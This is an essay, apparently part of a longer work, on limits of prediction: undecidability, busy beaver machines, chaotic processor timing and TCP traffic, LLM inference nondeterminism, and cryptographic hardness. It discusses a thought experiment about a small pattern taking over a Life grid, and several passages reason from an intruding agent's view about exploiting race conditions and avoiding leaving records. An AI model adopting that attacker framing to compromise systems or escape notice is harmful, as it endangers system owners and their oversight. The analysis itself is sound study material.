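Suppose somebody has written such a program, H, which takes the text of any program P and any input, and always correctly reports whether P would stop on that input. It is then easy to write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop when given its own text as input. If H reports that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop, and if H reports that P would run forever, D stops.

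When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how H works or how clever its author was. The halting problem is undecidable, meaning no single algorithm can answer every case correctly. An AI that runs on a computer is itself a program, so it can't decide halting for every program either. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to virtually every question about what programs do. Life has the same limit, because one can build a computer in Life that switches on a certain cell only when its program stops. Running a program answers the question only if it stops, since one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

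### A pinball machine that computes

Turing's result concerns abstract machines. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) extends it to a single particle bouncing among curved mirrors, a system similar to Heninger's pinball table.

A long string of binary digits can represent the particle's position. In a simple chaotic system, such as the doubling rule, each step shifts the string one place to the left. Anyone who has all the digits can easily predict the outcome, because the digit that will come first after t steps is already in the string, t places along.

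Moore's mirrors also change a few of the digits on each pass, and shift the string left or right depending on what those digits were. A Turing machine works the same way. It is an idealised computer with a head that moves along an endless tape. At each step it reads one symbol, replaces it and moves left or right, following a fixed table of instructions. With the right mirrors, the particle can therefore carry out any computation, and whether it will ever reach a certain region is the same question as whether a certain program will stop. No algorithm can answer that for every starting point, even if the coordinates are fractions we can write down exactly.

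Moore calls this "qualitatively stronger" than the unpredictability of chaos. Better instruments can't help, because the forecaster already knows the starting point perfectly. Statistics don't help either, since even long-term averages are impossible to compute in general. This unpredictability doesn't require errors to grow exponentially. Nearby paths in his systems typically separate more slowly, and whether a given system is chaotic is undecidable.

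No laboratory could build the machine, because it needs a ball whose position has infinitely many meaningful digits. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* reports a disagreement over how much this matters. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks such results are profound but have no implications for humans. Moore finds it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Wolpert is right that no finite object is strictly undecidable, but even very small programs can be extremely hard to predict.

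### 47,176,870 steps

In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver problem, which concerns such programs. Every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, is started on a tape of zeros. Some run forever, and S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any that stops. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide which of these machines halt by running each for S(n) steps, since any still running after that would never stop. Because no algorithm can decide halting for all Turing machines, none can compute S(n) for every n.

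The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Its entire program is a table with ten entries, and a modern computer can run it to the end almost at once. Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five. It took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping.

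*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof by an online group whose members mostly have no academic post. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but the group had only 181,385,789 to settle after leaving out duplicates and machines that differ only in instructions they never reach. It could settle the machines that stop by running them. To prove that most of the others never stop, the group looked for a collection of situations (the tape, the position of the head and the internal state) that included the starting one, that no step could lead out of, and in which the machine never stopped. The group wrote programs to find such collections, each able to deal with a large family of machines.

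All these programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine one step at a time. People can therefore predict the eventual behavior of a program that they could never run long enough to observe it, but they had to find a reason specific to that program. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys completed a version of the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical reasoning.

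Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). When they wrote, more than a thousand six-state machines were still unsettled, including one called Antihydra. Whether it stops depends on a sequence that starts at 8. Each number is 3/2 times the previous one, minus 1/2 if the previous one was odd. Antihydra stops if the sequence ever reaches a point where it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and a probability estimate puts the chance of Antihydra ever stopping at less than one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it runs forever. Conway called such claims "probvious", from "probabilistic" and "obvious".

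An agent that only has to act on a prediction doesn't need a proof, and it could safely assume that Antihydra runs forever. But probability estimates can mislead, and some models have given a 100% chance of stopping for machines that provably never stop. For another six-state machine, the estimated chance of stopping is two in five, which is too uncertain to predict reliably whether it will stop.

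Larger machines can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A machine with 748 states stops only if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, contradicts itself. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no one can prove the value of S(748) from those axioms.

### Is there a faster way than running it?

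Most plans depend only on what a program does in a limited time. An agent that needs to know a program's state after a million steps can run a copy for a million steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method finds its later state faster than running it step by step. In *A New Kind of Science*, he follows several starting patterns of one simple automaton. One dies out after 1,017 steps, while two others are still growing after ten million, with no sign of how they will end. Wolfram conjectures that many systems with simple rules are irreducible.

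The idea is also hard to define. Taken literally, it means that the only way to reach a given step is to go through exactly the same steps as the system. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, object that a program might go through slightly different steps and correct the result at the end. The system would then no longer count as irreducible, even though the program saved no time, so they propose a more careful definition. They also give a proof that no one can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about (log n)², where n is the size of the input. This rules out a large speed-up that works for every program. For any single finite computation, a very fast program exists that just prints the answer, but somebody has to find the answer first.

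The best-studied example is Rule 110, an automaton with a single row of cells. At each step, a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if the cells on both sides are 1. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a method for translating any Turing machine into a starting row, so this rule is universal too.

*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be efficiently translated into it. So if a vast number of processors working in parallel could jump almost straight to step t of Rule 110, they could also jump almost straight to the answer to any problem in P. Most computer scientists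 doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and claims that predicting a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. P-completeness doesn't show this. Even if the experts' doubts are correct, the result rules out only enormous savings from parallel processors, so a method could still be a thousand times faster than running the rule. In Life, Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm already achieves large savings on orderly patterns. It stores and reuses the outcomes of blocks it has already processed, and can advance some patterns trillions of steps in seconds.

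An agent may not need a shortcut. If it has an exact copy of a program and a faster computer, it will reach step one million before the original does. Much software also spends most of its time waiting for a person to press a key or another machine to reply, and a copy that receives the same inputs in advance doesn't have to wait.

An agent also doesn't usually need to know every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to simplify all 256 rules of the same basic type as Rule 110 by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks and tracking only part of the information in each block. They succeeded with 240. Rule 146, for example, looks random, but a much simpler rule predicts exactly which blocks of three cells will be entirely on. But a simplified forecast can be worthless. The one fully predictable summary they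 found for Rule 110 tracks the sequence 01010, which the rule never produces, so the forecast is always that the sequence will be absent.

### Could a small pattern take over the grid?

Predicting a system and controlling it are different tasks, as the pinball players showed. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021), independent researcher Alex Flint imagines a Life grid with 10^30 cells along each side. A designer may choose every cell in one corner, a square with sides of 10^20 cells. The rest of the grid starts at random, and the designer can't see it. Flint asks whether the designer could choose a corner pattern that makes the whole grid look like a smiley face after 10^60 steps.

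The corner is only one part in 10^20 of the grid, and almost everything else is hidden state. No pattern can be guaranteed to succeed. As one reader pointed out, the opposite corner might contain the same pattern turned upside down, with nothing in between. The grid would then stay symmetrical forever and never show a smiley face. Flint therefore asks only for a pattern that works for at least 99% of random surroundings.

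He suggests that the designer might succeed by building an AI out of Life cells, with sensors and the ability to move and grow. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes how, in empty space, fifteen gliders can construct anything that any number of colliding gliders could. The random region won't be empty, but Life hobbyists expect it to settle quickly into "ash", a scatter of small patterns that stay still or repeat. Although nobody can predict where each piece will be, the ash should be much the same everywhere, so a method that clears one part should usually clear the next.

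A rival AI is also very unlikely to arise there by chance. A given pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2^n chance of appearing at any particular place in a random grid, so a grid of 10^60 cells should contain it only if n is at most about 199. A pattern of that size, roughly a 14-by-14 square, is far too small for anything intelligent.

Clearing the ash is much harder than describing it. The corner machine can examine a distant object only by sending something into it, and the collision may scatter new debris. Oscar Cunningham, a Life hobbyist, fired gliders into ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping to cut a path. The collisions made more ash than they removed, and a column of ash grew towards the source of the gliders.

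Another hobbyist, itaibn, had more success with a single lane. In *Life inside the game of life*, a forum discussion, he reports that gliders sent 200 or 1,000 steps apart could clear a narrow path, in some runs 10,000 cells long. At intervals of 200 steps, it took about 20 gliders to extend the path by one cell. Gliders sent 30 or 100 steps apart did not seem to work, and neither did an attempt to widen the path. Some small objects in the ash also absorb gliders without being damaged and can block the path. Another contributor notes that no cleaning method can be foolproof, because somebody could design ash that sends back a false signal that an area is clear, but a machine that copies itself only needs to succeed more often than it fails.

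Later experiments made hobbyists more optimistic. After experiments in October 2021, Dave Greene commented on Flint's essay that a cleaning mechanism looked much more likely than it had a year earlier and might well succeed more than 99% of the time. Nobody had a complete design, though, and a path of 10,000 cells is a very small test for a grid 10^30 cells wide, where a machine would meet nearly every kind of rare obstacle. The answer seems to depend on whether engineers can build a machine that clears ash faster than it creates it. Such a machine wouldn't need to know the random cells in advance, but without that ability it would fail even if a brilliant mind controlled it.

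Flint also proposes that any pattern that gains control of a region much larger than itself must do so by perceiving, thinking and acting in ways recognisably like an AI. Itaibn disagrees. He argues that inventing the cleaning method might take great intelligence, but that the designer could then build it into the corner as a fixed routine, because the ash has so little variety. This seems right for Life, so the intelligence may all be used before the plan starts. Our universe is much more varied, so a fixed routine would be less likely to cope with everything it met.

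Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raises a different doubt about the comparison. Many Life patterns can lead to the same next pattern, so a machine in Life can erase disorder. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so a real machine can only move disorder somewhere else, which takes fuel. Even a complete success in Life would therefore show little about how easily a small machine could take over a real region.

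### Choosing programs that can be understood

Turing's theorem doesn't settle Flint's question, because his grid and his deadline are both finite. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs over unlimited time. Anyone can find out whether a program will stop within a billion steps by running it for that many steps. An attacker usually needs to know something even narrower, such as what one version of one program will do with one message in the next second.

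The agent can also choose which programs to deal with. Programmers usually write software they expect to understand, not programs like Antihydra, and engineers can prove mathematically that some programs do what they should. If the agent can't predict what one target will do, it can try another, and if its own plan involves a program it can't predict, it can write a simpler one.

The same theorems apply to defenders. By Rice's theorem, no scanner can catch every harmful program and also pass every harmless one, and no attacker's tool can find every flaw in every program. Whoever chooses the program has an advantage over whoever must analyse it. An attacker can deliberately write code whose behaviour is hard to work out. But a defender can refuse to run any program that it can't show to be safe, though it will then turn away many harmless ones.

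## Real processors and networks: chaotic timing, repeatable results

A Turing machine works in steps, and it makes no difference how long each step lasts. A real processor can take very different amounts of time to run the same instructions. Main memory is much slower than the processor, so the chip keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. When a program reaches a fork, the chip starts on the likelier branch before it has finished the test that decides between them, and discards the work if that branch was wrong. How much time these techniques save depends on what the program did earlier, and for some programs the speed appears to vary chaotically.

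### Chaos in a program's speed

In *Chaos in computer performance* (2006), Berry, Gracia Pérez and Temam ran 26 standard test programs on a simulated processor similar to the Pentium 4. They recorded how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle and how often the data it needed was missing from each of two caches, averaging over blocks of a million or more instructions.

The speed of one program, the file compressor bzip2, rose and fell about every 600 million instructions but never repeated exactly. That could be noise or chaos, and a list of speeds shows only a tiny part of the processor's state. The researchers therefore used delay-coordinate embedding. They took 14 readings from the list, spaced 153 million instructions apart, and treated them as the coordinates of one point in a 14-dimensional space. Then they moved along the list to get each later point. A theorem by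 Floris Takens shows that, under certain conditions, the path of these points has the same structure as the path of the system's full, hidden state.

If the readings were pure noise, the points would spread through all m dimensions, one for each coordinate, and the number of pairs closer together than a distance ε would grow as ε^m. For bzip2 it grew as about ε^2.3, and adding coordinates beyond nine hardly changed the exponent, so the points lay on a low-dimensional structure. The researchers also tracked pairs of nearby points and found that the gaps between them grew exponentially at first, which is the mark of chaos.

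They put the Lyapunov exponent at between 0.6 and 1.2 bits per billion instructions, where each lost bit doubles the error. At 0.9 bits per billion, someone who knows the program's speed to within 0.01%, or about 13 bits, would lose that knowledge after about 15 billion instructions, roughly an eighth of the run. A measurement a thousand times finer would extend this by only 11 billion instructions.

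The speeds of two other programs, galgel and fma3d, were also chaotic, while those of applu and apsi were periodic. The speed of vpr was irregular but did not pass the tests for chaos, perhaps because many such programs use pseudo-random numbers.

A simulator may not behave like a real chip, so Mytkowicz, Bradley and Diwan (2007), in *Experimental evidence of chaotic dynamics in computer hardware*, repeated the bzip2 experiment on an IBM POWER4+ processor. They read the chip's built-in event counters, because saving the machine's one gigabyte of memory every 100,000 cycles would produce a terabyte every 40 milliseconds and overwhelm the program under study. After filtering out noise, they again found that nearby points separated exponentially.

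They estimated the dimension at 5.6, against 2.3 on the simulator. They call their various estimates surprisingly consistent, but one implied that five coordinates were enough, and an object of dimension 5.6 does not fit into five dimensions. They also urge "extreme caution" with such methods, which are sensitive to noise and need expert interpretation. The evidence for chaos is good, but the exact figures are uncertain.

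*Computer systems are dynamical systems* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and Bradley, 2009) examines much smaller programs. *The Nonlinear Dynamics of Computer Performance*, Bradley's summary of the project, describes a three-instruction loop whose cache misses were chaotic on an Intel Core 2 machine but periodic on a Pentium 4. Reordering the instructions reduced the largest Lyapunov exponent by 25%. So an agent that tests a program on a different chip may learn little about its timing on the original one.

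Chaos was not the main obstacle to forecasting. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) tried to predict the last 4,000 readings from four programs. They found the past moment most like the present one and predicted that events would take the same course again, a method Lorenz had used on the weather. For the chaotic loop, the typical error in cache misses was 0.8% of the range of the data. For a similar loop that filled the same matrix in a different order, it was 3.2%. The errors were far larger for gcc, which translates source code into machine code (14%), and for the speech recogniser sphinx3 (20%). The loops ran on a different processor from the two large programs, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results fit Garland and colleagues' conjecture that complexity makes the large programs unpredictable in practice.

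It is also unclear whether the simulated processor should be called chaotic. The simulator is an ordinary program, so restarting it from the same bits should reproduce the same speeds exactly. Berry and colleagues compared moments within one run that looked alike in a few averages, rather than changing the starting state slightly and rerunning the simulator. The caches and other parts of the chip may have held quite different data at those moments, and the researchers suggest that this might explain the sensitivity they observed. If so, an outsider's difficulty in predicting the speeds comes from hidden state at least as much as from the growth of small errors.

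### The same answer at a different time

Chaotic timing does not change the file that bzip2 produces. Berry and colleagues warn that their results do not make a program's final result variable or unpredictable. Designers build chips so that a cache changes how quickly a value arrives but not the value itself, and so that the chip discards the results of a wrongly chosen branch. An agent that cares only about a program's output can usually ignore the chaos in its timing.

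Timing can still matter for security. Engineers have used the unpredictable internal state of processors to build random-number generators, which help people create secret keys. Spectre, an attack published in 2018, reads secrets from memory by timing how quickly certain data arrives after the processor has discarded a wrongly chosen branch. Individual timings are noisy, but the attacker can average repeated measurements.

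### Chaotic traffic from fixed rules

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) is a set of rules computers use to send data over the internet and share its links. Each sender has a congestion window, which limits how many unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. It raises the window until a packet is lost, then cuts it back and starts raising it again. When packets arrive faster than a link can carry them, they wait in a buffer, and when the buffer is full, new arrivals are lost. Each sender's losses therefore depend on what the others send.

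Veres and Boda, in *The Chaotic Nature of TCP Congestion Control* (2000), simulated such a link with no random input. With two senders and a 20-packet buffer, the windows settled into a simple repeating pattern and returned to it after a disturbance. With a slower link and a four-packet buffer, the pattern showed no sign of repeating in more than four hours of simulation.

They then set up 30 senders on one link. After 50 seconds, they increased one sender's window by a single packet and compared the result with an undisturbed run. Within a few seconds, the two runs looked completely different. When they disturbed the most sensitive sender, the Lyapunov exponent was about 1.11 per second, which means that differences roughly tripled every second.

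Later work undermined another claim by Veres and Boda, that TCP by itself makes traffic self-similar, meaning equally bursty over seconds, minutes and hours. Guo, Crovella and Matta, in *How does TCP generate Pseudo-self-similarity?* (2001), traced the bursts to TCP's behaviour under severe congestion. When a retransmitted packet is also lost, the sender doubles its waiting time before trying again. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of a wait of 2^k round trips is proportional to p^k. This produces pauses of widely varying length, but TCP usually stops doubling at 64 times the shortest wait, so the pattern disappears over longer periods. The simulation behind the claim lost about 16% of packets, a rate then found only in badly congested parts of the internet. Figueiredo, Liu and colleagues, in *On TCP and self-similar traffic* (2005), reanalysed the original data and concluded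 that the traffic was not self-similar.

Traffic can be chaotic without being self-similar, though, and chaos does not require heavy losses. In *On the Prospects of Chaos Aware Traffic Modeling* (2002), Fekete, Maródi and Vattay simulated three senders that lost fewer than one packet in a thousand. When they changed each window by 0.01, all three senders were behaving differently two minutes later than they had without the change. They also recorded which sender lost each packet. After each loss, the sequence had an average of 2.586 possible continuations, compared with three if the losses were random and one if they were periodic.

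In the same simulations, a sender that halves its window also rounds the result down to a whole number. Differences smaller than about 0.001 therefore vanish once every sender has halved its window, much as a logic gate removes noise from a voltage, but larger differences grow. Rounding leaves a finite number of distinguishable states, so the traffic must eventually repeat. With two senders, the researchers found that it repeated every 1,744 packet losses. With three, they estimated about 10^15 states and did not expect ever to see it repeat.

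Fekete and colleagues conclude that TCP is usually chaotic, but a few small simulated networks are weak evidence for so general a claim. *Quasiperiodic route to chaotic dynamics of internet transport protocols* (2005) also reports that simulated TCP may often be chaotic. On a real link, people start and stop downloads all the time, so fixed rules alone do not determine the traffic. *TCP AIMD dynamics over internet connections* analysed windows recorded on real connections and found both a chaotic component due to the protocol and a random one due to other traffic. The early simulations also used versions of TCP that newer ones have largely replaced, so we can infer little about today's internet from their growth rates.

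Chaotic traffic still delivers the right data. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, resends whatever is lost and puts everything in order at the other end. Two downloads of a file may differ in the timing of every packet and still produce identical copies.

### When timing changes the answer

Programs often run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 7. Each reads the number, adds 1 and writes the result back. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 9. If both read 7 before either writes, both write 8 and one addition is lost. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the threads' relative timing.

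A race condition contributed to the blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003. Two processes in an Ohio utility's alarm software wrote to the same data at once, and the alarms stopped without the operators noticing. General Electric, which supplied the software, said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. Engineers had an exact copy of the code but not of the timing, so they had to insert artificial delays to reproduce the fault.

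An attacker may not need to predict the timing if it can keep trying. Dirty COW, a race condition in Linux from 2007 to 2016, let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The exploit ran two operations repeatedly until they happened to collide.

Messages between computers can race as well. Suppose a bank keeps two copies of an account containing $100. One message adds $10 and another adds 10% interest. A copy that receives the deposit first ends with $121, and a copy that receives the interest first ends with $120. Distributed databases keep the copies the same by making their machines agree on one order before acting, but that order may still depend on which message arrived first.

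The order in which a computer adds numbers can also change more than the last digit of the total. Take the three numbers 10^17, −10^17 and 1, in the double-precision format that most software uses:

(10^17 + (−10^17)) + 1 = 1

10^17 + (−10^17 + 1) = 0

Near 10^17, the numbers this format can represent are 16 apart, so adding 1 to −10^17 leaves it unchanged. Rounding errors are usually far smaller than this.

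Even tiny numerical differences can change the sentences a language model writes. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into word choice, to zero. At that setting the model always picks the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score, so one might expect 1,000 identical answers.

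The 1,000 answers included 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City".

He's group found that such differences came mainly from changes in how many requests the server processed together, not from parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. A server groups requests from several users into a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. The same batch gives the same bits each time, but a user who sends the same prompt twice can't control how many other people are using the server. The group rewrote the main operations so that each request's numbers are always added in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical.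 In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved one took 42.

Hardware faults can also change an answer. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a recount showed that the computer had given one candidate 4,096 votes too many. One flipped bit can add exactly that number (2^12), and investigators who found no error in the software suspected a cosmic ray. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) reported that about a third of Google's machines had at least one correctable memory error a year. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads rows of memory so rapidly that bits change in adjacent rows.

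### Making runs repeatable

Engineers can make a program's run repeatable by recording everything that differs between runs. A tool called rr, which began at Mozilla, records the program's outside inputs, including network data and clock readings. It also allows only one thread to run at a time and records when each thread takes over. It marks these points by counting the branches the program has passed instead of using clock time, because a replay takes a different amount of time. A programmer can then replay a crash as often as necessary, with every value the same.

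In the developers' 2017 tests, recording slowed most programs by less than a factor of two, but it slowed a job that normally used several processor cores at once by a factor of nearly eight. A recording also captures only the run that happened, so a race condition that shows up once in three million hours will be captured only if someone is recording at the time.

Engineers can look for such faults with deterministic simulation testing. The makers of the database FoundationDB designed it so that a cluster of machines could run inside one thread, with a simulated clock, network and disks. A single starting number, the seed, determines every random choice. The simulator delays messages, cuts connections and crashes machines far more often than in normal use. If a test fails, running it again with the same seed reproduces the failure exactly.

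The FoundationDB team put a great deal of work into this, developing its own extension of C++ and building the simulator before it had a working database. The simulator cannot test outside software that doesn't follow its rules, and it is unreliable for finding performance problems because it replaces the real timing of processors and networks with its own. Antithesis, founded by FoundationDB veterans, instead runs ordinary software inside a fully deterministic simulated computer. Customers don't have to rewrite their programs, but each simulated computer has only one processor core.

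This repeatability benefits whoever controls the machine. A company that has recorded an intrusion can replay it until its engineers understand every step. An intruder can run the same program on its own computer, choose the seed and repeat an attack until it works there. But it can't make the company's server use that seed or schedule its threads in the same order, and the intruder may not know how busy the server is or which processor the server uses. Many operating systems also randomise where a program's data sits in memory, so two copies with identical files can differ as soon as they start.

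These differences matter only if the attack depends on them. An agent that can choose among several flaws will prefer one that works whatever the timing. If it has to use a race condition, it can keep trying. It can restart its own copy after a failed attempt, but a failure on the real server may crash the program and leave a record for an engineer to find.

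## Ciphers and hash functions: unpredictability by design

Processor speed is hard to predict as a side effect of the techniques that make processors fast, whereas cryptographers create unpredictability on purpose. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message into ciphertext, which should look random to anyone without the key. A hash function uses no key, and turns an input of any length into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. Both are discrete, deterministic and reproducible. Most of the designs are public, so attackers can run exact copies as often as they like, yet a good cipher is still about the best protection a digital system can have.

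### One flipped bit

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always gives an output of 256 bits. In the usual computer code for text, the letters b and c differ only in their last bit (01100010 and 01100011). Their hashes, written with one character for every four bits, begin like this:

b: 3e23e8160039594a...

c: 2e7d2c03a9507ae2...

Over the full length, 120 of the 256 bits differ, close to the 128 expected for two random strings. Flipping one input bit changes about half the output bits, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect.

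Ciphers are also sensitive to small changes in their input. The most common cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. It scrambles 16 bytes at a time, in 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on the length of the key. A round swaps each byte for another from a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with part of the key. A change to one byte spreads to four bytes after the first round and to all sixteen after the second.

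This sensitivity resembles chaos, but its effect on forecasting is very different. Two pinballs that start close together stay close for several bounces, so a rough measurement still gives a short forecast, whereas a nearly correct input to SHA-256 gives no useful forecast of the output. The sensitivity doesn't hinder anyone who has all the necessary information. Anyone with the exact input can compute the exact output on any machine, and anyone with an AES key can run the cipher backwards to recover the message.

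Exponential growth also helps the defender. An attacker who is missing k bits of a key has to try up to 2^k possibilities, so each bit the designer adds to the key doubles the attacker's work.

### Why ciphers don't use chaotic equations

Many researchers have been tempted by the resemblance to build ciphers from chaotic equations. Van Nostrand and Altair checked several commonly cited applications of chaos theory and gave cryptography a "Strong No". Their check was quick rather than thorough, but there are good technical reasons for the verdict.

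The doubling rule shifts a number's binary digits one place to the left at each step. If a cipher used the starting number, say 0.1011, as its secret key and output the first digit after the point at every step, the outputs would be 1, 0, 1, 1, and an attacker could read the key directly from them. Published designs are less naive, but they need extra scrambling to hide the starting value, and that scrambling then provides most of the security.

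Rounding can also send the sequence into a short loop, and if the sender's and receiver's machines round differently, the receiver can't decrypt the message. AES works on bytes and has no rounding.

Physical chaos has a small role in choosing keys. A well-known random number generator filmed lava lamps, but Van Nostrand and Altair point out that the lamps supplied only a starting value for an ordinary program. They suspect standard software would have done as well.

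### A cipher that no intelligence can break

In the one-time pad, the key is a string of random letters as long as the message. The sender numbers the letters from A as 0 to Z as 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. If the message is STAY and the key is HQBP, the ciphertext is ZJBN.

An attacker who tries every key will find that HQBP turns ZJBN back into STAY. But NVGJ turns it into MOVE, and other keys turn it into every other four-letter word, so the attacker can't tell which word was sent.

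Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, proved this in the 1940s. Write P(m) for how likely the attacker thought message m was before seeing the ciphertext c. The probability afterwards is

P(m | c) = P(m) × P(c | m) / P(c)

For any message m, exactly one of the 26^4 keys produces the ciphertext c, and all keys are equally likely. So P(c | m) is 1/26^4 for every m, and therefore P(c) is also 1/26^4. By Bayes' theorem, P(m | c) = P(m), so the attacker learns nothing from the ciphertext except the message's length. The proof assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power, so it holds even against an infinitely intelligent attacker.

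Shannon also proved that this security requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so the two sides must share in advance as much secret key as they will ever send text. They must also never use any part of the key twice. If they do, subtracting one ciphertext from the other removes the key and leaves the difference between two readable messages, from which codebreakers can often work out both. American codebreakers read parts of nearly 3,000 Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had printed some pages of key more than once.

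Encryption can keep a message secret without preventing someone from changing it. An attacker who has guessed that ZJBN means STAY can, without learning the key, replace it with TEWT, which the receiver will decrypt as MOVE.

### Searching for the key

Few people can exchange gigabytes of random key by courier, so nearly everyone uses short keys, to which Shannon's guarantee doesn't apply. If an attacker tried every 256-bit AES key on a page of encrypted English, almost certainly only one would give readable text. The ciphertext therefore determines the message, and only computational hardness keeps the message secret. Undecidability doesn't help the defender, because a search through a finite list of keys always ends.

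It may not end soon. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

A computer that counts through all 2^256 keys (about 1.2 × 10^77) with ordinary irreversible operations must use at least this much energy per key, or about 3 × 10^56 joules in total. The Sun emits roughly 10^34 joules a year. Counting alone, without testing any keys, would take the lifetime output of more than two trillion Suns.

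The same calculation is much less reassuring for 128-bit keys, because counting through them needs only about 10^18 joules, which the world's power stations generate in a few days. But testing a key takes far more energy than counting it. If a very good chip used a ten-billionth of a joule on each test, the full search would take about 300 million years of the world's current electricity supply.

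These figures depend on Landauer's minimum, which a computer that never erases anything could in principle avoid, though nobody has built a large one. More importantly, the figures apply only to an attacker who tries the keys one by one, and a clever attacker would look for a shortcut.

### Two quantum shortcuts

Quantum computers, which exploit the way quantum states can combine and interfere, provide two well-known shortcuts. One is Grover's algorithm (1996), which can search N keys in about √N steps. Finding a 256-bit key takes about 2^128 steps, which is still far out of reach, and finding a 128-bit key takes about 2^64. Because the steps have to follow one another, sharing the search among a hundred machines makes it only ten times faster. Doubling the length of the key restores the original protection.

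Shor's algorithm (1994) is much more dangerous, because it breaks the public-key systems that protect most of the internet. These systems let strangers communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a key. In RSA, the oldest in wide use, the public key includes a number N that is the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer can't feasibly recover them from N when N has 600 digits.

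The algorithm works by finding a repeating pattern. For N = 15, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7^2 = 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share with 15 its prime factors 3 and 5. If one starting number doesn't work, another usually will. For a 600-digit N the period is enormous, and only a quantum computer is known to find it efficiently. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve systems, the other common public-key type.

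No existing quantum computer is anywhere near large enough to break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, but governments have begun replacing them with "post-quantum" systems, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum attack. They have some reason to hurry, because someone who stores encrypted traffic today can decrypt it once a suitable machine exists.

### Hardness that nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that any of these systems, old or new, is secure, whether by showing that factoring is hard or that AES has no fast attack. *ai could end encryption as we know it*, from the American think tank FAI, describes the security of public-key encryption as an open mathematical problem. A proof of security would have to settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Checking a key is easy, so if P equalled NP, finding one would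 be easy too, at least in the theorist's sense.

AI may already have refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one must set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a long formula holds. The hypothesis is that the worst cases take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the company had checked the proof with Lean, a proof checker like Coq. It also reports that the outside experts examining the proof, two of whom had helped to formulate the hypothesis, didn't want their involvement taken as certification.

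Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula. Even if the proof is correct, then, refuting the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a famous hardness assumption, this way would not make any practical problem easier, including breaking a cipher.

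### An hour on a laptop

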